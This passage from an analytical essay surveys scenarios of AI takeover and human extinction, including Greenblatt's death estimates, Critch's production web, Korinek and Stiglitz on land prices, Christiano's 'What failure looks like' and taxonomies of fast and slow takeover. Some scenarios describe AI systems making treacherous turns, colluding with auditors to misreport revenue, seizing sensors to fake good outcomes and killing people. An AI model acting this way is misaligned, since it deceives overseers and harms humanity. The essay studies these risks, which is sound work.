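where κ is what the AI could produce with all the resources, x is the share people need, and b is their welfare before AI. In his model b is about 0.63. If people need 1 per cent of the resources, α has to be at least 0.61 when κ is 100, and at least 0.99 when κ is 10,000. The required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more productive.

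This seems to contradict Greenblatt's view that an extremely small motive might be enough because the two measure concern for people differently. Greenblatt considers the share of its resources an AI would give up for people, while Mohseni considers how heavily people's welfare counts against each paperclip. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources has to value people more than a billionth of all the paperclips it could ever make, which may be an astronomical number of paperclips. Mohseni also accepts that the required weight may stay well below 1 if the AI's goal has a limit, or if technology reduces what people need as fast as it increases what the AI can make.

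An AI could also have reason to keep people alive because others value them. It might later meet aliens who would offer it something in return for our survival. A more speculative idea is acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Civilisations elsewhere that cared about people like us might reward AIs that spared them, and an AI that expected this might spare us without ever meeting those civilisations. Christiano thinks such arguments are quite strong when keeping people alive would take so few of the AI's resources. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might store our brain-states and sell them to aliens, but says that one version of the acausal argument has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it.

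### Greenblatt's estimates

Based on these considerations, Greenblatt expects that about half of the people alive at the time would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, and he puts the probability of human extinction in that case at about 25 per cent. He counts forced changes to someone's mind as death if the person would consider them as bad as dying, and counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

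He treats deaths from industrial expansion separately from deaths in the struggle for control. For expansion, he gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month, or rival AIs might be unable to slow down without losing to one another. An AI might also neglect to keep people alive, as people and organisations often neglect things that take little effort if they care about them only a little.

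Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He raises the chance of survival a little because some AIs might care a lot, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. He expects expansion to kill about 30 per cent of people on average.

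In cases where expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for control to kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. It could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. Like Turchin and Denkenberger, he expects a weaker AI to be more violent, and other AIs' failed attempts to take control could add to the deaths. He also sees a 4 per cent chance that an AI causes extinction because it actively wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them, perhaps because its training left it with strange preferences about humans.

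Together these come to about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings the expected share of deaths across all cases to about half.

In a slow takeover, fewer people may die in the struggle if the AI waits until it is much stronger than everyone else. But waiting wouldn't prevent the deaths from expansion, which depend on the AI's goals once it has won.

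The estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. The reader who described the AI with the stars gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that an AI would have any of these reasons to keep us alive. Using the midpoint, 12.5 per cent, in the same calculation lowers the estimate from 70 per cent to 10, and almost everyone would then probably die. Nobody has a good way to measure this probability. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and he later reduced it to about 20 per cent.

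He doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do, since humanity would lose its power and most of its future either way. Soares is also more concerned about the long-term future than about exactly how people would die. One commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so the difference between a 25 and a 90 per cent chance of death is enormous to them.

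### Living on without power

People who survived might live in very different conditions. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and destroy all other life while it kept people in a shelter. Soares mentions a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might enslave people while it still needed them to build its infrastructure, but it might need only a few of them, and they don't expect this to last long.

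Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a milder case, in which the AI has no interest in the Earth and moves into space. Before leaving, it sets up an "AI nanny" to stop people from building another AI or weapons that could reach it. People might then live much as they do now. But they would lose any chance of a future beyond the Earth, so this would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

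Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, has argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni thinks this holds if people care only about what they consume, because an AI with limited goals could satisfy them using few resources. But many people also want to be able to correct the system that governs them, which they could do only if the AI cared enough to accept correction.

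Some very unequal partners in biology stay together for a long time, such as people and their domesticated animals. The weaker partner usually survives because the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of most complex organisms, have lasted for well over a billion years. But the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

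Even the AI that leaves for space could eventually cause human extinction by shading the Earth with its solar collectors. If people tried to attack the collectors or build a second AI, it would probably stop ignoring them and sterilise the planet. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that people might prevent this by persuading the AI that their survival has some small value for its goals.

The restrictions could also be fatal. People who couldn't build advanced AI or spacecraft would have fewer ways to protect themselves from engineered diseases or an approaching asteroid. They could die out long after the takeover from something the AI hadn't caused, because it had stopped them from building what they needed to survive.

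## Competition for resources among many AI systems and firms

In the scenarios so far, one AI system ends up in control, and whether people survive depends on its goals. But people could also lose the resources they need to survive even if no system were in control and no one planned it. Many automated firms might each buy slightly more land, water and electricity every year, for ordinary commercial reasons, until people couldn't afford enough.

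### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a well-known version of this story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means power is spread among several actors instead of belonging to one. In the story, technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and communications to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work. It spreads through nearly every industry, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

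The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, alongside a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity and a site. Critch calls this group of firms the "production web", and together they can keep running without buying anything from outside it. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these firms, who leave with generous retirement packages.

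At first people do well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. This also makes it hard to take the firms to court, since competition law tends to focus on harm to consumers. The firms stop using human-run banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms then have less and less reason to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until nobody can survive.

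Each firm roughly maximises production in its own industry, so the web behaves a little like a paperclip maximiser split into thousands of companies, but nobody chose this goal for the economy as a whole. Critch blames competition, which he calls a "robust agent-agnostic process" because it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, whoever is in front.

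Critch tells the story in three versions to make this point. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries either follow them or lose influence. Everyone dies in all three versions. Critch wrote the endings, so their agreement isn't evidence that competition would have this effect. But the stories do explain why he thinks fixing or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, since another would take its place.

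### Whether obedient AI would prevent it

Christiano wasn't convinced. He argued that an AI that ran a firm faithfully for its shareholders would also automate everything, join the same trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. But it would still use the proceeds as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, it would put as much effort into securing them as other firms put into building factories. He thought Critch's story relied on AI systems being misaligned with their owners in the usual way, and that Critch hadn't explained how the firms would stop serving their owners' interests.

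Critch replied that people would drop out of the decisions a little at a time. At first, an automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to decide more on its own. It may warn the board members that its decisions will suit them less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to stop delegating, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Small losses of influence could add up. If each round of delegation left the board with 99 per cent of its previous influence, a hundred rounds would leave it with about 37 per cent.

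This explains how owners could lose touch with their firms. It explains less convincingly why those firms would let their owners suffocate, since an AI that kept even a little of its original concern for them would have a strong reason to act by then. Critch therefore also needs to explain why that concern would disappear.

### Selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made an evolutionary argument in 2023. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the claim that evolution generally favours selfish species, that future AIs are likely to be among them, and that this may lead to human extinction. AI systems don't have to breed for selection to affect them, as long as they differ from one another and companies copy the ones that make the most money.

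As an illustration, suppose there are two groups of automated firms of equal size. One group reinvests everything and grows by 30 per cent a year. The other spends some of its income on keeping people healthy and fed, and grows by 25 per cent. After t years, the second group's share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.30/1.25)ᵗ)

The second group's share falls from a half to 12 per cent after 50 years and to 2 per cent after 100. But the group becomes about 70,000 times bigger in the first 50 years, so its shrinking share wouldn't by itself harm anyone. People would suffer if the selfish firms could outbid the group for something scarce or take what it had by force.

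Christiano thinks that caring about people would slow a firm down far less than this. If it reduced a firm's yearly growth factor by only a millionth, the caring group would still have just under half of the total after 10,000 years. Critch agrees that supporting people would take a tiny share of resources in the long run, but he thinks that firms that want only growth could quickly get ahead in the early years, while firms are still competing for position. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, which suggests a small handicap, though even a delay that short might matter in a close race.

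Competition could also make the change hard to undo. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take back control, and disconnecting the systems could bring down essential services and markets. Governments can't easily remove AI from their armed forces either, because a modern army without it would be outmatched.

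People can be dependent in this way without losing control. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the aims, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

### Industries that don't need people

In 2024 Critch developed the production web into a broader prediction he called extinction by industrial dehumanization. He divides the economy into two parts. The "machine economy" contains the industries needed to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The "human economy" contains those that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, farming, education, entertainment and looking after the environment.

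The machine economy currently needs people as workers and customers, but it would no longer need them if AI and robots could do all of its work. For example, a mine could sell metal to a factory that makes mining robots, and the factory could buy its electricity from a power station that the robots maintain. Because these businesses sell to one another, they would lose no sales if every person died.

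That could lead to pollution and the depletion of resources. A chip factory has to protect its equipment from dirty air and water, but it has no commercial reason to keep the nearby river fit to drink from. A data centre might be cooled with groundwater that a town or farm also needs. Today people limit such damage through laws and lawsuits, and by refusing to work for a company or buy from it. These checks weaken as the human economy shrinks. Critch also thinks the process might kill people through armed conflict.

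Critch doesn't think that making AI obedient would solve the problem, because some of the people giving the orders would accept machines replacing humanity as a species. He calls this attitude "successionism". Some successionists think humanity deserves to die out. Others see AI systems as our children, or care more about their own short-term goals than about what happens afterwards. Critch expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to knowingly tolerate the replacement of humanity and to gain power from it until they die too. He bases this partly on his impression from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would be content with human extinction if it served some other goal.

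Critch also estimated a 35 per cent chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) and that this would lead to extinction. He gave a further 50 per cent chance that humanity would survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He placed most of this second risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

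The two figures add up to 85 per cent, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival. They also imply that if we survive the first stage, the gradual route has about a 77 per cent chance of killing us (50 out of 65). The figures are Critch's personal judgements rather than the output of a model. He asked readers to treat them as forecasts he would like people to prove wrong.

Critch proposes preserving the wealth and influence of industries that serve people, which would have a commercial interest in policies that keep their customers alive. He thinks health care is the most promising of these industries and has co-founded a health technology company, so he would profit from part of what he recommends.

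### Machines that bid up the price of land

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied how people could lose resources through ordinary prices, without any theft or pollution. They start with an economy in which machines can do any work that people do. If K is capital, H is human labour and M is machine labour, output is

Y = F(K, H + M)

The wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. Adding machines makes labour more plentiful, so the wage falls, and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. Total output still rises because the machines produce too. If investors can build more capital quickly enough, the wage recovers. The supply of land is fixed, however, so once land limits production, wages fall and landowners get the gains.

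A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose output is √(T × L), where T is land and L is all labour, human and machine. The wage is then ½√(T/L). If machines make labour 100 times more plentiful and the amount of land stays the same, output and rents rise tenfold, but the wage falls to a tenth of what it was.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AI systems that nobody owns and that spend what they earn on themselves. They compare the result to the theory of Thomas Malthus, who thought that population growth would always use up gains in living standards. Machines need energy, silicon and aluminium, and every year they get better at turning these into computing power, while people's need for food and space hardly changes. In the early years most people gain from the machines' high productivity, but later the machines become so numerous that they push the price of land and energy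 beyond what people can pay. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, because people might decide they can't afford children.

The following illustration shows how quickly this could happen. People and machines each spend 50 a year on a fixed stock of land, and each side gets land in proportion to its spending. People's spending stays the same while the machines' spending doubles every year. After t years, people's share of the land is

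50 / (50 + 50 × 2ᵗ) = 1 / (1 + 2ᵗ)

| Year | People spend | Machines spend | People's share of land | Price of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,600 | 3% | 16.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 51,200 | 0.1% | 512.5 |

Nobody takes anything from people in this example, and they have as much money as before, but the same 50 gets them less and less land. By the fifth year, their share of the land is down to about what indoor farms would need for their solar panels, on the earlier estimate, and after that they would go hungry.

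The result depends on who controls the machines' spending. If people own all the machines and receive everything they earn, the machines' 51,200 belongs to people, who decide what happens to all the land. If people control a tenth of that spending, their share of the land falls to about 13 per cent after five years and then settles near 10 per cent. These averages can hide large differences between people. If half of the original 50 comes from people who own no machines, that group can afford only 0.05 per cent of the land after ten years, even if other people own all the machines.

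People could also keep their land by refusing to sell it. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt they would, because machines may be more patient than people and able to offer more. They suggest forbidding people to sell land to AI systems, which would create a kind of human reservation. People would also need permanent rights to some of the energy, or an income that rose with its price. All of this assumes that the machines respect property rights or that somebody can make them.

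Ownership might not protect people's influence for long either. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats still had enough to live on, so their example illustrates a loss of power but not a loss of the means to live.

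Data centres' electricity use gives some idea of how far machines are from competing with people on this scale. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. That was around 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and about 0.2 per cent of the world's total energy use. The agency expected the figure to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, growing by roughly 15 per cent a year. If machine spending grew at that rate in the land example, people's share would take about 25 years, rather than five, to fall to 3 per cent.

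These figures don't measure how much power AI systems have over people. AI uses only part of the data centres' electricity, and the rest runs things like email, video and bank records. People own the data centres and buy what they produce. A government could hand its most important decisions to an AI system without noticeably increasing its electricity bill, and people could stay in charge of data centres even if they grew a hundredfold.

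### Getting what we measure

If people saw the price of land rising like this, they would presumably try to stop it. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano explains why they might fail. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate. It doesn't work for helping that person decide whether the candidate would make the country better, because nobody can check the result quickly. AI will make us much better at the first kind of task than at the second.

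He expects that, over time, society will pursue what it can measure at the expense of what it wanted. Companies will make profits by manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Police forces will reduce the number of reported crimes by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors will own shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. For a while, people will notice these problems and fix them. Eventually the system will become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and that AI will also pursue something measurable instead of what people wanted.

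In Critch's story, people have plenty of cheap goods while they are losing the power to protect their farmland. Anyone who judged the economy by its output would think it was doing very well. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He calls this "going out with a whimper".

He also describes a more violent ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these could make a treacherous turn once society depended too heavily on automation to recover from a widespread failure. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. The systems wouldn't have to agree on a plan, because the same crisis would change all their incentives. In a quieter version, military leaders discover one day that an order they have given has no effect.

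### The economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. People also influence companies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting products. But Kulveit and colleagues think that these systems' need for people may matter more, and that we overlook it because nobody has lived without it.

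A government that gets its revenue from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, the government would lose both reasons to look after people. Ideas have also always needed living people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it after its followers were gone.

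AI systems already pass on some traits by accident. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but it is an early example of a pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily.

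The three systems can't be relied on to correct one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Attempts to help can also shift the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue.

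Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and a wider audience for their art than before but are marginal within modern states. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Firms stop making resource-intensive goods for people because AI customers pay better. People might be unable to afford food or housing, even though entertainment is cheap and plentiful.

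The argument that people would lose influence is stronger than the argument that they would die. Keeping everyone alive would take only a tiny fraction of a machine economy's resources. People would die out only if every government, company and AI system with enough resources to support them failed to do so, whether by choice, through neglect or because of competition.

### Objections and replies

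*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes optimists who reject the starting point of the argument for slow takeover. They expect AI to take over parts of most jobs without replacing most workers. They point out that earlier waves of automation destroyed some jobs but created others and made workers more productive. If the same happens again, companies and governments will still need people, and the argument fails. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. If AI can do that too, there may be no harder work left to move to. Whether this happens depends on how capable AI and robots become, which can't be settled from the history of earlier machines.

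Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without any serious opposition. A new technology makes changes possible, he argues, but people decide whether to make them. How they react will depend on what they expect as well as on what AI does, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it. He thinks the biggest upheaval may come before advanced AI arrives, because people see it coming.

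His criticism is partly fair, but the stories do include opposition. *What failure looks like* includes popular movements for reform, which Christiano expects to be poorly directed, and countries that slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. In the third version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano and Critch assume that the opposition loses. They give reasons why it might but don't show that this is inevitable, and early opposition would have a much better chance than late opposition. But conflict wouldn't necessarily make people safer, since Critch lists it among the ways they could die.

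People might also use taxes and votes to keep their share of resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, and considers the objection that A-corps would accumulate much of the world's wealth. It answers that governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs. Taxes may discourage AI systems from working less than they discourage people, partly because people value their free time and AI systems may not. People could also still elect their representatives and regulate AI.

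The usual reply is that governments might lose interest in doing this. *Position* (2026) compares the future to countries that live off oil, because a government that earns its money from oil or AI has less reason to look after its citizens. It recommends passing a tax on AI use before that happens. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have used oil money to provide many citizens with jobs, subsidies and public services while giving them little political power. The comparison therefore gives much stronger support to the fear that people would lose influence than to the fear that they would lose their livelihoods.

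Another objection is that handing power to AI might be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that shared our interests could make better decisions than we do. Refusing to let it could be a grave mistake. The essay also suggests that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they arise. It gives a rough guess that these problems are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

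*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* takes nearly the opposite view. It says that gradual disempowerment would happen by default even if developers succeed in making AI do what each user wants, and that people would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards. The two essays partly disagree about what success would mean. An AI that obeys its user will help a company replace its workers if the company asks, whereas an AI that cares about everyone might warn the company about the consequences or help it reach an agreement with its competitors.

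People with AI systems they could trust might also ask those systems whether humans were losing control and what to do about it. Good advice would help most while people could still act on it. If they asked only after their government had stopped needing their taxes, labour or military service, they might be unable to follow advice to reform it.

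## How the literature separates slow takeover from sudden loss of control

Researchers often separate slow AI takeover from sudden loss of control, but they use different criteria. Some consider how fast AI improves, others what causes the damage, who is responsible or whether anyone intends to kill. The same scenario, such as the paperclip maximiser, can therefore be sudden by one standard and slow by another.

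### One abrupt event or many small harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk, which Kasirzadeh associates with superintelligence, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

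In a decisive catastrophe, a single system does the damage. It can reach almost every part of society, and each gain makes the next one easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause separate problems in particular sectors, and the problems make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Her main example is the "perfect storm", a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. People censor themselves because they assume somebody is watching. Criminals hijack networked fridges and mirrors to attack power grids. The world economy has split into an American-led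 bloc and a Chinese-centred one. None of these problems threatens humanity's survival by itself.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. People who no longer trust the news or their governments start to riot. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

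Earlier harms matter because they can leave society unable to recover from a later shock. Suppose society can recover from any shock smaller than 100, and small harms lower that limit by 5 every year. It could recover from a shock of 60 today, but not after eight years. Anyone who looked only at the final shock would think the catastrophe was sudden, even though society could have recovered from the same shock eight years earlier.

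Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an argument for existential risk has to explain how people's options disappear permanently. Interconnection explains how the collapse in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm scenario could spread around the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

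In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, people lose control of events, but neither an AI system nor anything else gains it. Jedlička nevertheless groups this scenario with the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, because both develop slowly. The perfect storm ends with the economy breaking down, whereas in gradual disempowerment the economy may work better than ever while people lose their influence over it. Someone looking for signs of breakdown could therefore miss gradual disempowerment completely.

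### Fast and slow takeover stories

Researchers also sort takeover stories by three questions. Do AI's abilities jump suddenly, much faster than past progress would suggest? Does one system take over, or do many? And did people specify the wrong goal, or did training produce a goal nobody chose?

The classic fast story is the "brain in a box", in which one system becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Critch's "flash economy", also a fast story, several systems become superintelligent within months and, to avoid fighting, agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors. People enjoy free housing and food in the first year. By the second year they depend on the machines completely, and any country that tries to slow down falls behind.

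The slow stories include the production web and both endings of *What failure looks like*. In a later story by Christiano, people train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report revenue the factory never earned. Engineers fix this and many similar problems, but eventually the easiest way to make everything look good is to control what the cameras and sensors show. The systems seize the cameras and sensors, then kill or disempower anyone who could interfere. In Kokotajlo's slow story, many AI systems are working throughout the economy when one buys more computing hardware, improves itself faster than the others and gets far enough ahead to defeat them all.

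In this scheme, "fast" and "slow" describe takeoff, so a scenario's label may not match how quickly people die or lose control. The flash economy counts as fast, but people die gradually as the machines use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The violent ending of *What failure looks like* counts as slow, although human control could end abruptly when a crisis sets off a chain of failures.

Slow stories also rely on different assumptions from fast ones. A fast story needs an explanation of how a system that starts with almost nothing could defeat everyone, but not of why people fail to respond, because they have no time. In a slow story, people see things going wrong for years but keep using the systems, usually because they would lose money or fall behind their rivals if they stopped. The AI can be much less capable than in a fast story, since people have already given it factories and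 power stations to run.

Evidence that AI is improving gradually would make the "brain in a box" scenario less likely, but it wouldn't show that people are safe. People would still disagree about whether companies and governments would respond well to several years of warnings.

### Who causes the harm and who intends it

Turchin and Denkenberger arrange dozens of possible catastrophes in a grid, according to how powerful the AI is and whose actions cause the harm. The AI's power gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. The source of the harm indicates whether prevention should concentrate on scientists, governments, society as a whole or the AI itself. For example, a mistaken command to a robot army is human error with a fairly weak AI, while mass unemployment comes from the interaction of many people and firms. The paperclip maximiser is a misaligned AI that has already taken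 over the Earth.

They define a hard takeoff as one in which a single AI gains control of the world within weeks or months. In a soft takeoff, many AIs develop at the same time over several years. They acknowledge that these definitions mix up the length of the process with the number of systems involved, and they think the number may matter more. For example, if two AIs are in conflict and one of them cares about people, that could put people in danger, because the other might threaten to release a virus that would kill everyone.

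Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, instead classify "omnicides", events that kill all or almost all humans, by who intends the killing, if anyone. The intention may come from states, institutions, individuals or an AI. They count an omnicide as intentional even if somebody meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. By that rule, the perfect storm would be an intentional omnicide if its wars killed nearly everyone, even though nobody wanted humanity to die out.

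In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story, robots become legal persons and join the workforce in 2030, and soon do most of the producing and consuming. Solar panels for the machines become more profitable than farming, so people run out of food. Machines kill some violent protesters "as pests", but most deaths come from starvation and other side effects of the machine economy. Critch and Tsimerman presumably call this unintentional because those killings aren't what wipes out everyone else.

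A paperclip maximiser could belong in either category. It intends people's deaths if it kills them because they might switch it off, but not if it covers their farms with solar panels and they starve. Using their bodies as material is harder to classify, because its aim is only to get the atoms, but it can't take them without killing the person. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of intentional killing by AI, a group of AI systems wins a war, keeps the survivors entertained while it secretly builds an economy that doesn't need them, and then harvests all living things for materials and fuel. The war already involves an intention to kill, so the story doesn't show how they would classify a machine that harvested people without fighting a war first.

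They leave out extinction through falling births because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case this is a conceptual or moral failing. The omission matters here because falling births could be the slowest route to extinction. People might be unable to afford children, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's account of machines that bid up the price of land. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that AI-designed entertainment and drugs could become so addictive that people stopped having families.

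If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to die out, which would leave plenty of time to change course. But if births stopped altogether, the last people would die in little more than a century. Humanity would then be extinct without anyone having been killed, so this case would fall outside Critch and Tsimerman's scheme.

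### A chain with fast and slow links

A sudden takeover needs several things to happen quickly. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks the process into six links:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has all the knowledge it needs or has gaps.
3. If it has gaps, it fills them quickly or slowly.
4. It turns its knowledge into control of something that could cause a catastrophe, again quickly or slowly.
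5. Its knowledge and control together make it capable of causing that catastrophe.
6. It misuses this ability immediately, later or never.

Luuk defines fast as minutes to a couple of weeks and slow as months to years. Catastrophe comes quickly if the system already has the knowledge it needs or gets it fast, then gains control fast and immediately misuses that control.

There are three main routes to takeover. In the first, something dangerous already exists and only a weak security barrier keeps the system from using it. The second is purely digital, so the system can test its ideas at computer speed. In the third, the system has to invent new physical technology, such as advanced nanotechnology. Luuk argues that slow physical testing prevents this third route from being fast. A superintelligence might choose better experiments than people do, but it would still have to wait for the results.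 For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

He illustrates the argument with a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses an idea to test. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

If a tenth of the ideas are productive, an agent with β = 0.9 chooses well 91 per cent of the time, while an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time. The first agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, but never exceeds a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

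Even a perfect chooser needed about nine tests to finish, so it would take about nine minutes if each test took a minute, but about nine months if each took a month, however intelligent it was.

The simulation clarifies the argument but isn't independent evidence for it. Luuk assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, and the agent tests one idea at a time. A system with thousands of automated laboratories could run many tests at once and might replace some with calculation. The ninefold limit also depends on the values of β that he compares. He acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. His basic point still seems right for technologies that need a series of slow experiments, each building on the last.

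His argument makes a takeover in a fortnight less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a slower one. A system that needed five years of experiments could spend those years working for its owners and using their laboratories. In *AI 2027*, for example, the fourth link is slow and the misuse comes later.

### Where the paperclip maximiser belongs

Kasirzadeh uses the paperclip maximiser as her main example of decisive risk, although turning the Earth into paperclips could take years. In her account, it first gains control of computers, then spreads through the economy and infrastructure, and each gain helps it make the next. This sounds more like a process than a single event. Her graph of the two types of risk has no units on its time axis, so it doesn't show whether "abrupt" means hours or years.

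In Bostrom's 2003 version, the label "decisive" fits how people lose control, but not necessarily how they die. Takeoff takes days and the first superintelligence has no rival, so the takeover could be abrupt too. The deaths could come more slowly, since on the earlier estimates dangerous waste heat would take about nine years to build up, and taking Mercury apart would take about three decades.

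Kasirzadeh's "decisive" label fits the paperclip maximiser less well if the maximiser spends ten years earning its owners' trust. The takeover is then slow, but "accumulative" would also be the wrong label, because one system is following a plan and society doesn't have to be falling apart. Kasirzadeh's two types combine the pace of a catastrophe with the number of systems that cause it, so they leave no obvious place for a slow takeover planned by a single AI.

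The table separates these features for four scenarios.

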